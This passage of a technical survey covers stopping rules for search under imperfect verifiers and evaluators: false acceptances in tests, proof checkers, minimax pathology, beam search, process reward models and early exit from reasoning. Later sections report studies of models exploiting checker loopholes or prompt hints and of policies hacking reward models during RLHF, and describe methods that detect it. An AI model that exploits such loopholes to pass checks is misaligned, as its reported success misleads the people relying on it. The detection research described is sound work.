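A long run of rejections can also mean that the test is broken. *VerifierBench* (2026) had language models write verifiers for agents' tasks. In one set of runs, about a third of the 222 verifiers rejected every candidate, right or wrong, and these produced more than 93% of all false rejections. If a third of the tests in the five-try example were broken in this way, regardless of task difficulty, there would be a 58% chance after five rejections that the test was broken. A pass would be just as trustworthy, since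 a broken test never gives one. But after five rejections, the agent would probably do better to rewrite the test than to try a sixth patch.

### Stronger models and weak tests

Iyengar reports replicating Stroebl and colleagues' finding about model strength, but uses a different measure. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which falls as models get stronger, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which rises. On HumanEval, Iyengar's measure rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with model strength was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

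The two results are compatible. A strong model's mistakes tend to be near misses that simple tests don't catch, but it makes fewer mistakes overall. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong model is right 87% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 96% of its accepted programs are correct.

The strong model's advantage disappears on a task it rarely solves. If it succeeds 2% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers still pass, only 6% of the answers that pass are correct, and the search usually ends within a few tries. Giving a stronger model harder tasks while keeping the old tests is therefore risky, even if those tests worked well before.

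A developer can correct for part of this when the check gives graded scores. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 reached a fixed passing score more often than those from the 8-billion version. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. After that change, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only nine of the 19, which is what chance would produce. A fixed set of pass/fail tests has no passing score to adjust. With either kind of check, a developer who changes the model needs to measure the false acceptance rate again.

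### Leaving a task for another one

An agent with many tasks has another reason to stop early on each, because a rejection makes the current task seem harder than one it hasn't tried. Meir and colleagues prove that, if all tasks come from the same pool, the agent solves the most by trying every unsolved task once before retrying any. This also holds for an imperfect verifier, as long as its error rates are the same for all tasks and it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

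They compared this policy of taking turns among problems with working on each problem until an answer passed, using 1,319 school mathematics problems and a budget of one try per problem on average. With a perfect verifier, taking turns solved 81% and finishing each problem first solved 34%. With a verifier that passed 8% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of correct ones, taking turns solved 69% and finishing each problem first solved 52%. Finishing each problem first solved more with the imperfect verifier because false acceptances let the model move on from problems where it was stuck. This counts as an improvement only because the score subtracts nothing for wrong answers. With more tries, both policies levelled off at 94.4% with the imperfect verifier, compared with 99.0% for a perfect one.

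An agent that can already identify hopeless tasks can do better than taking turns. Bae (*Give Up to Get More*, 2026) estimated each problem's difficulty from a related model's past attempts. Using these estimates raised the share solved on the hardest problem set from 14% to 27% at 16 tries per problem. On the four hard problem sets that Bae tested with faulty verifiers, a 2% false acceptance rate removed about 40% of the gain, and a 5% rate removed nearly all of it. At 5%, a hopeless problem has a 56% chance of falsely passing within 16 tries, so most such problems leave the pool with wrong answers.

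Bae concludes that false acceptances must be much rarer than correct answers, and that unit tests and proof checkers usually meet this condition. The second claim seems too optimistic for tests that agents write themselves, since even the strictest in Lu and colleagues' collection may have passed about one wrong patch in nine.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It accepts a faulty proof only if the checker has a bug, so $f$ is practically zero and the precision ceiling is 100%. As $f$ approaches zero, the limit $\alpha/(cf) - \beta$ grows without bound. A pass after a million rejections is as trustworthy as a pass on the first try, so the only reason to stop is the cost of computing.

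Even with an exact checker, the cost of each try can limit how many are worth making. With such a checker and SWE-bench Lite's spread of difficulties, the chance that the next try succeeds after $n$ failures would be about $0.12/(0.83+n)$. If a solution were worth 1,000 times the cost of a try, the agent should give up after about 120 failures.

The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement matches the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so $3-5$ equals $0$. A translation that overlooks this can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. If one translation in 100 has a mistake that makes the statement easy to prove, and the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving the intended theorem, a checked proof is about ten times as likely to come from a mistranslation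 as from a real solution.

The risk that the formal statement is wrong doesn't grow with each try, because the statement stays the same throughout the search. With weak tests, every new wrong candidate is another chance for a false acceptance. A mathematician can read the formal statement once before the search begins, and if it is right, the agent can safely make as many tries as time and compute allow.

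## How far ahead should an agent look, or how long should it think, when its estimates are faulty?

An agent can use extra computing power to look further ahead instead of drawing more candidates. A chess program can examine positions more moves away, and a language model can reason for longer before it answers. The agent still has to decide when to stop, but it now relies on estimates at every step, not only when comparing finished candidates.

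### What another step of thinking is worth

In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose what to analyse next by how much the analysis is likely to improve its move. Russell and Wefald developed this idea into a general theory, which they set out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Suppose an agent currently estimates the value of each action $a$ at $m_a$, and a computation with cost $c$ would change these estimates to $m'_a$. If the agent will act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

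$$E\big[\max_a m'_a\big] - \max_a m_a - c.$$

A computation is worth running only if it might change the agent's choice. Tuisov (2026) points out in *Search as Computation Allocation* that a computation can reveal a lot of information and still be useless for the decision. The agent should stop when no computation has positive value, even after accounting for the computations that might follow it.

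*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of a choice between two plans. Plan A succeeds half the time. Plan B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent can simulate plan B, and each simulation is as likely to succeed as the plan itself. Suppose success adds 1 to the agent's score and each simulation subtracts 0.005.

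Both plans start with an estimated value of 0.5. A successful simulation raises the estimate for B to 0.556. A failed one lowers it to 0.444, in which case the agent chooses A. The expected payoff after one simulation is the average of 0.556 and 0.5, or 0.528, so the simulation is worth 0.023 after subtracting the penalty for running it.

Suppose it succeeds. Another success would raise B to 0.6, and a failure would return it to 0.5, level with A. Neither result would give the agent a reason to switch to A, so an agent that looks only one computation ahead stops here. But two failures in a row would lead it to switch. The best rule at this cost is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and nets 0.532, compared with 0.523 for the agent that looks one computation ahead.

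*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) calls the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but the assumption can still work well. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello relied on it and beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function. An improved version, described in Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep while examining about one sixtieth as many positions.

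Hay and colleagues prove several results about the best stopping rule:

- Whenever the one-step rule continues, the best rule does too. Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early but never too late.
- The average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. In the example, knowing B's true success rate would add 0.083 to the payoff, so the average can't exceed 17.
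- There may be no limit on the number in a single search. In the example, any two simulations starting from a tie have a 4/9 chance of cancelling out, so about 1.7% of searches are still tied after ten simulations.
- Some problems do have a firm limit. If B's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and A's is known, the best rule never runs more than $1/(4c) - 3$ simulations. That is 47 at a cost of 0.005.

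They also tested a stopping rule of this kind in the board game Go. Their program stopped simulating once another simulation seemed unlikely to change its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version.

### What if the simulator is wrong?

All these results assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. Tuisov proves, as a counterpart to the earlier result about free candidates, that an agent never expects a computation to have negative value if the resources it uses are ignored. But an agent with faulty estimates uses those same estimates to calculate the value of thinking further, so it will never conclude that more thinking would make its decision worse.

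Suppose the simulator in the example leaves out an obstacle, so that plan B succeeds one third of the time but its simulations succeed two thirds of the time. An agent that chose A without simulating would succeed half the time. An agent that follows the best rule chooses B in 80% of cases, each time expecting a success rate of 0.6, and succeeds 37% of the time overall. The agent does worse if simulations take less compute and it therefore runs more of them. If it continues until successes and failures differ by three, it chooses B in 89% of cases and succeeds 35% of the time overall.

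The agent could allow for doubt about the simulator by assigning a probability $d$ that the simulations have nothing to do with B's real success rate, even though they produce the same mix of results as a sound simulator would. This multiplies every expected gain from simulating by $1-d$, which has the same effect on the stopping rule as dividing the cost by $1-d$. If $d$ is one half, the agent should run one simulation instead of an average of 3.6. But it can't learn $d$ by running more simulations.

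Russell's Othello program had a milder version of this problem. It predicted the benefit of further search from statistics on how the best next position usually scores. These statistics show how much further search tends to change the score, but not whether the change makes the score more accurate. The program's wins suggest that its evaluation function was good enough for this not to matter much.

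### When looking deeper leads to worse moves

Programs for games such as chess usually choose moves by minimax. The program builds a tree of possible moves down to some depth, scores the positions at the bottom, and works backward, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. Around 1980, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied simple models of games in which searching deeper led to worse moves, an effect researchers call minimax pathology.

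*Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) gives the equations for how errors spread up the tree. In the simplest case, every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player about to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose that 38.2% of positions are lost, which keeps the share the same at every level, and that the program misjudges each position at the bottom independently with a probability of 10%.

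We can now work out the errors one level up:

- In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program mistakes it for a win if it misjudges either of them, which has probability $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%.
- A won position has only one winning move 76% of the time. The program then overlooks the win if it misjudges the result of that move and judges the other correctly, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.9$, or 9%. When both moves win, it has to misjudge both, which has probability 1%. The average is 7.1%.

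Repeating the calculation with these new error rates gives 13.7% and 14.3% at the second level. When one move wins and the other loses, a program that breaks ties at random chooses the losing move with a probability equal to the average of the two error rates.

| Extra levels searched | Lost position judged won | Won position judged lost | Wrong move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
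| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 36.6% | 30.8% |

If the program searches enough levels ahead, its choice of move becomes no better than random. Minimax treats every judgement at the bottom of the tree as certain, so it doesn't choose the move with the highest posterior mean. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem that more evidence can't hurt an agent with correct beliefs. A program with access to its error rates could weigh the judgements by their reliability, or use the shallower search.

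### Why chess programs mostly escape

In practice, searching deeper made chess programs much stronger. *Minimaxing* (Kaindl, 1988) describes a tournament between versions of the chess program Belle that differed only in search depth. Each extra level added about 250 Elo points, enough to score about 80% against the version searching one level less. Researchers have offered several explanations for why real games differ from the models.

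The most common explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games have similar values. Nau tested this with a game in which players take turns dividing a board of squares and discarding part of it, until the last square decides the winner. With randomly marked squares, deeper search could make play worse. When he set up the board so that positions one move apart tended to be about equally strong, deeper search no longer made play worse. Chess is more like the second version, since a player who is a queen ahead is still winning after most sensible moves.

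Pearl thought that early wins and losses were more important, because a program can recognise a finished game without error. Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* gives some support for this. His program played worse with deeper search when it recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them throughout. Kaindl doubts that this explains why deeper search helps in chess, because usually fewer than 0.1% of the positions in one program's searches were finished games.

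Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, argues that the early models described the errors unrealistically. If positions have a range of values, those further down the tree are more often clearly won or clearly lost, so an error of a given size is less likely to make a win look like a loss or a loss look like a win. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, found that using a range of values is enough to remove the pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, even when neighbouring positions are unrelated. But the pathology returns if the evaluator can give only a few different scores, and it is more likely when there are many moves to choose from.

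Looking further ahead can still make decisions worse. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where this happened in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) found the same problem in the search method behind the Go program AlphaGo. This method concentrates on promising moves and averages the results. Nguyen and Ramanujan used artificial games in which a single wrong move often loses. Their theorem covers only an extreme setting, in which the search spreads its effort almost evenly over good and bad moves, but their experiments showed the problem in other settings too.

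A coding agent has no opponent, so the table doesn't apply to it directly, but some of the same risk factors are present. A pass/fail test gives only two scores, each step allows many possible edits, and one wrong line can break a working program. An agent that plans many edits ahead and judges each imagined result as pass or fail shouldn't assume that a longer plan is better.

### Searching for the most probable translation

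Machine translation was an early example of the same problem in language models. A translation model gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. Beam search looks for the most probable translation by repeatedly extending a fixed number of partial translations by one word and keeping the most probable results. A wider beam keeps more partial translations at each step and usually finds a more probable whole translation.

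Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that translations got worse beyond a certain beam width in almost all of the eight language pairs they tested, mainly because wider beams produced translations that were too short. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search algorithm, which always finds the model's most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the algorithm can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from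 30.3 with a beam of width 10 to 2.1 with exact search.

A model can rate an empty translation above a complete one because each added word lowers the translation's total probability. If each word of a 20-word translation has a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of only 0.08%. A model that assigns even a 0.1% probability to ending the sentence immediately will therefore rate the empty translation higher. A narrow beam usually avoids this mistake, but only because ending immediately is rarely among the ten most probable first steps.

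When Stahlberg and Byrne limited exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9 on about half of the sentences, slightly better than the 37.0 that beam search achieved without knowing the length. So the scores were useful for comparing translations of the right length, and thorough search did harm only when it could pick the short translations that the scores wrongly favored. As in the earlier example with the flawed top 5% of scores, excluding the affected candidates may work better than stopping early.

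*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that the most probable output was still often empty in LLaMA models, which are more than ten times the size of the earlier ones. When it wasn't empty, the most probable output of the versions trained to follow instructions was usually a good answer.

### Discarding good partial solutions

Current systems can guide a search with a separate evaluator instead of the model's own probabilities. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. The system writes several possible next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, and continues from those. This should save the effort of finishing solutions that have already gone wrong.

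In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared verifier-guided search with repeated sampling of complete solutions. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead with one finished solution. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32.

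The guided search did worse on harder problems, where it was supposed to help most. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, it was 2.5 points ahead with one solution and 37.8 points behind with 32. The comparison even favoured the guided search, because it wrote eight possible steps for each one it kept.

Yu, Li and Wang studied a related evaluator, which predicts whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer. To find out why searches failed, they completed partial solutions several times to see which could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the system had written usable partial solutions and then discarded all of them.

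These losses add up over a long solution. If the evaluator has a 3% chance at each step of discarding every usable partial solution, the search still has a usable one after ten steps 74% of the time, but after thirty steps only 40% of the time. Best-of-N keeps every finished candidate, so a better evaluator could still find the right one later, but it could not recover partial solutions that a search had discarded.

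Relying less on the evaluator helped. When the system chose partial solutions at random, with better odds for those with higher scores, it kept a usable one 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often. On the harder problems, giving partial solutions nearly equal chances worked better than following the scores closely. Finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result also helped, which suggests that the evaluator's scores were more reliable for complete solutions than for incomplete ones.

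These results may overstate the disadvantage for many uses. Counting a problem as solved when any of 32 answers is correct assumes that something can pick out the right one, as a proof checker can. A system that has to use the same faulty evaluator to choose an answer would lose some of the benefit of repeated sampling. The evaluators were also small, and Yu, Li and Wang did not test whether larger ones would do better.

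*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares guided search with best-of-N, in which the evaluator has to choose the answer. Guided search was no more accurate, despite using more computing power. Two methods that rely on the scores at every step did significantly worse than best-of-N. One of them used the Gittins index, a rule related to the reservation value. It was among the worst methods with these faulty scores, although it is optimal when values are exact.

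The best width for a search depends heavily on how noisy the scores are. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives a maximum useful beam width that grows exponentially with $(\Delta/\sigma)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average advantage of correct paths over wrong ones and $\sigma$ is the noise in the scores. If the relationship is exactly exponential, halving the noise would increase the maximum width from 3 to 81, for example. In tests on 5,975 questions, the best width was 1 when the model's own probabilities guided the search, which means searching did not help. A process reward model supported a much wider beam.

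*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proposes treating each score as uncertain and choosing partial solutions that hold up under plausible errors. This is a sensible way to handle noise, but someone still has to decide which errors are plausible.

### Does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

A reasoning model usually extends a single chain of thought before it answers, without a separate evaluator. It judges its own earlier steps, so it can correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks both kinds of change as the limit on tokens (words or parts of words) rises. Additional reasoning helped less at higher limits, and longer reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers. One open model, R1-32B, continued to benefit for longer than another of the same size, s1-32B.

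Whether accuracy rises depends on the balance between these changes. Suppose a model is currently right on a share $a$ of problems, and further reasoning would correct a share $g$ of its wrong answers and spoil a share $l$ of its right ones. Accuracy rises only if

$$(1-a)\,g > a\,l.$$

If a model's initial answers are 50% accurate, revising them raises accuracy when the model corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 80% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than four times the spoiling rate. The same revision process can therefore help on hard problems and do harm on easy ones, unless the model's confidence indicates which answers to leave alone.

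*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning up to a point, after which the model becomes unstable, repeats itself and gets less accurate. It also reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average. The second finding is weaker evidence that long reasoning does harm, because a model may write more when it has started badly or when the problem is hard. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy problems right with 1,000 tokens and 50% of hard ones right with 8,000, but only 20% of the hard ones if it has to stop at 1,000. Its longer answers are less accurate than its shorter ones, but stopping early would lower its accuracy on the hard problems.

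Experiments that vary the amount of reasoning on the same task avoid this problem, and some show large benefits. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 stayed almost perfect on logic tasks as they grew larger. DeepSeek V3 got worse on some of them, and when it had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to chance or to zero. R1 and V3 differ in training as well as in how much they reason, so comparing V3 with and without reasoning better isolates the effect of reasoning.

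*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested how well models find particular sequences in long texts. All of them did much worse with little or no reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 became clearly more accurate as its token limit rose. The harder versions of the task needed far more reasoning than the basic one, and GPT-5.4 did not do as well on them at any limit.

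The evidence of harm comes partly from older and smaller models, and the GPT-5.4 results suggest that stopping early can be the bigger mistake on a difficult task. The benefit of longer reasoning also has to justify the cost, since 8,000 tokens cost 16 times as much as 500. Before setting a limit for a new model, a developer should therefore measure its accuracy at several token limits on the same problems, separately for easy and hard ones.

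## Can an agent's own scores or confidence show when to stop?

A developer who has problems with known answers can use them to measure where more search stops helping. An agent without such problems has only what it observes during the search, and if it observes only scores, it can't tell whether the highest ones are accurate.

Take the earlier example, in which the top-scoring 5% of candidates are worthless, and compare it with a world in which those candidates are as good as their scores suggest. The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so every possible sequence of scores is equally likely in both. Any rule that uses only the scores therefore stops after four draws equally often in both worlds, and picks a candidate from the top 5% equally often. Only the results differ:

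| | True value if the top scores are sound | True value if the top scores are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 4 draws | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Stop at 50 draws | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Ideally, the agent would draw fifty candidates in the sound world and four in the flawed one, but no rule based on scores alone can do that. If a score-based alarm goes off in 90% of flawed searches, it also goes off in 90% of sound ones. More scores don't help, because they never change the odds that the agent is in one world rather than the other.

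The agent can still act on its prior beliefs. If it considers the two worlds equally likely, it should draw six candidates, which gives an expected true value of 0.73. Drawing candidates won't change how likely it considers each world. If it knows where the flaw might be, it can also hedge by discarding the top 5% and drawing fifty candidates. This yields 0.93 in both worlds, only 0.05 less than the best result in the sound one.

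An agent can also observe more than scores, such as its own confidence or the evaluator's internal state, but the same argument applies to these signals. If worthless candidates could match good ones on everything the agent checks, it still can't tell which kind it has found. Each extra signal makes such a match less likely. But relying on a signal means assuming that real flaws show up in it, and testing that assumption requires candidates whose true values are known.

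### A plateau in the score

One simple rule is to stop when the best score levels off, which assumes that the true value starts to fall at about the same point. In both worlds, the best of $N$ candidates stands at percentile $N/(N+1)$ on average, so one more draw raises it by $1/((N+1)(N+2))$. A rule that stops when this gain drops below 0.01 makes nine draws, and one with a limit of 0.001 makes 31. The stopping point depends only on the chosen limit, so it is the same in both worlds. In the flawed world, the true value peaks at four draws, then falls to 0.54 at nine and 0.19 at 31.

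*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulated computing cluster that trains language models. Many of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model. In about 60% of these jobs, the model eventually exploited the reward model, and its results on outside tests peaked and then fell.

One rule stopped a job when its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, had nearly leveled off. It caught 38% of the hacking jobs and also stopped 25% of the others. Of the jobs it stopped, 57% were hacking, the same share as for a crude rule that stopped every RLHF job halfway through. The first rule did badly because the simulated loss levels off at about the same point in hacking and healthy jobs.

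A rule that stopped a job after two consecutive falls in the outside test results caught 99% of the hacking jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the others. But those results are noisy measurements of true quality, and an agent without labels doesn't have them. Zhang and colleagues also chose the shapes of the curves, so the simulation can't show how often real training runs have curves like these.

### An implausibly high score

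An agent might instead distrust any implausibly high score. This works in the earlier example, where one candidate in 100 had an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and a candidate that scored 8 was worth only 0.08 on average.

If the two distributions are swapped, the errors always have a standard deviation of 1, but one candidate in 100 comes from a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 10. The distribution of scores does not change, because a score is the sum of a true value and an error. But a candidate that scores 8 is now worth 7.92 on average, so the agent should accept it instead of continuing to search.

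Rejecting very high scores assumes that the evaluator makes extreme errors more often than the sampler produces extreme successes. That seems reasonable for routine tasks, where most good answers are about equally good. It is riskier in research, where one idea in a thousand may be far better than the rest. A pass/fail check gives the agent no unusually high scores to reject, because a faulty patch that passes gets the same result as a correct one.

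### Confidence during reasoning

A reasoning model often settles on an answer long before it finishes writing. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for a trial answer after each reasoning step. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the trial answer first matched the model's final answer.

Early-exit rules are meant to save those tokens. Some stop the model when it assigns a high probability to its trial answer, and others when it gives the same trial answer several times in a row. Both are based on the assumption that a settled answer is probably right. Min and colleagues checked the trial answer at the first point where each kind of rule would have stopped the model on five sets of hard problems. The answer was wrong 44% of the time with a 95% confidence threshold, and 64% of the time with a rule that required three identical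 answers. They point out that the model might still have ended up wrong if it had continued.

Final accuracy is a better test. With full reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking averaged 81.7% across the five sets. DEER, a stopping rule based on confidence, averaged 81.3% with 22% fewer tokens. A rule that stopped when consecutive trial answers agreed averaged only 23.2%. With a smaller Nemotron model, DEER was three percentage points less accurate than full reasoning. It also used 31% more tokens, because the trial answers themselves take tokens.

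Even DEER checks more than confidence with Qwen3 models. It also requires the model to try to end its reasoning after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that the version without this condition had the lowest accuracy of the three it compared on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, adds a check for repetition. A small model compares each reasoning step with the one before. When a step adds nothing new, PUMA checks a trial answer, and it stops only if confidence in that answer is above 98% and the answer stays the same at the next repetitive step. This saved 26% of the tokens on average without lowering average accuracy.

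A model's internal activations can also show when it has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from those activations. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence retained 97% of the model's performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also retained 97% of performance and saved 50% of the tokens. Such signals can be less clear on harder problems. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found a sharp rise in its learned exit signal on MATH-500 and on simple programming tasks, but not on GPQA or a recent mathematics competition.

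Early exit can also keep a model from abandoning a right answer, as *LYNX* (2025) shows in one example.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms for a rule that tracks the model's uncertainty about the answer and stops when it detects a lasting change. A false alarm here means reporting a change that hasn't happened. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the model has firmly settled on a wrong answer, because the change in uncertainty is real.

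### When the model is confident because it found a loophole

An agent searching against a flawed evaluator may also become confident because it has found the flaw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created loopholes to study this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. In one setup, they trained small models on hard mathematics problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer or any multiple of 5. In others, the prompt gave the answer away, either openly ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is...") or disguised as the question's index number. They counted a response as a shortcut if it was accepted only with the loophole or hint in place.

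Models tended to commit to an answer early in their reasoning when they took a shortcut, and to gain confidence more gradually when they solved the problem honestly. A rule that stops at high confidence would therefore tend to stop sooner when the model takes a shortcut.

When a model commits early to a few answers, that can be a warning that it is taking a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each signal ranked a random shortcut as more suspicious than a random honest solution, so guessing would score 0.5. With the multiples-of-5 loophole, the model's own estimate of whether its answer would pass scored about 0.47, while a measure of how far its internal probabilities had already narrowed to a few answers scored about 0.9. On programming problems with a similar loophole, the model's own estimates scored at most 0.57 and the internal measure scored 0.77.

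Computing the internal measure doesn't require the correct answer, but Zhang and colleagues needed known loopholes to show that early commitment indicates a shortcut. They also kept only challenging mathematics problems. On an easy problem, a model that knows the answer would presumably commit early too.

### Predicting whether more work would help

An agent's confidence that its current answer is right doesn't show whether it should continue searching. An agent whose patch has a 30% chance of working should continue if it is likely to find the remaining problem, and give up otherwise.

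The chance that a fresh attempt will succeed is closer to what the agent needs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimate this probability before they try a programming problem. But the probability isn't enough by itself if the check sometimes passes wrong answers.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of success made before, during and after attempts at 100 difficult software tasks. Three leading models of early 2026 attempted the tasks, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

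| Model | Actual success rate | Prediction a quarter of the way through | Prediction three quarters through | Prediction for the finished patch | Ranking of finished patches (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 |

Falling confidence during a run is a poor reason to abandon it, because confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts in successes and failures. Claude's predicted chance of success fell slightly more in successful runs (46 percentage points against 38), so a rule that abandoned a run after a large fall would have lost some successful ones. Gemini's predicted chance of success before starting averaged 99%, so an agent that kept trying whenever it expected to succeed would almost never stop.

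Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its predictions more realistic. With GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount. Rescaling GPT's original predictions to fit the known outcomes reduced the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates to one percentage point, compared with 30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But rescaling requires known outcomes, and it corrects the estimate of how often patches fail without improving the ranking of good patches over bad ones. With Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs seemed to improve the ranking, but with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

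### Unusual internal representations

The evaluator's internal representation of an answer may reveal a problem that its score doesn't. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. It condenses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and is trained to keep only the information that predicts human preferences.

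Miao and colleagues first record these numbers for answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They then measure how far each new answer $s$ lies from those ordinary answers:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the ordinary answers and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where ordinary answers barely differ. An answer is an outlier if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers are expected to lie that far out. A rising share of outliers during training is the signal to stop.

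Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently appeared as outliers. In a test on Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model, Miao and colleagues used this signal to stop training early. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from full training and to those from training with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

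The evidence is limited because GPT-4 checked for answers that were repetitive, overcautious or off topic, so it would have counted an exploit that read like a good answer as normal. The pattern also depends on InfoRM's representation, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to exploits.

The method seems better suited to training than to best-of-N. Reinforcement learning can push a model toward answers it would hardly ever have given before, while best-of-N chooses among the base sampler's ordinary answers. In the 5% example, the worthless candidates are part of that ordinary output, so a detector that flags 1% of it can catch at most a fifth of them.

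### Search agents that decide they have enough evidence

An agent that looks up documents to answer a question has to judge when it has found enough. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) studied this with two small open models and questions that each required several facts. The 3-billion-parameter model used all eight of its allowed searches on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before HALT's check had found support for every required fact.

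HALT replaces the agent's judgement with a checklist of the facts that an answer would require. After each search, a separate model checks whether any retrieved sentence supports each fact, and the agent stops searching once every fact has support. When a language model wrote the checklists from the question alone, HALT reduced the smaller agent's searches by 2% to 18% with little or no loss of accuracy. Simply asking a model whether the evidence was sufficient led to premature stops on HotpotQA, one of the three datasets.

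Roh and Han used the checklist to prolong the larger agent's searches that had ended too soon. On 511 such questions from HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using the full search budget gave 31.1%, no better than stopping when the checklist was complete. Accuracy rose by 26 percentage points on questions where the extra searches completed the checklist, and by only 3 points on the others.

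HALT's checking model was trained on 9,626 labelled examples. It tests whether a sentence supports a fact but not whether the sentence is true, so a false document could satisfy the checklist.

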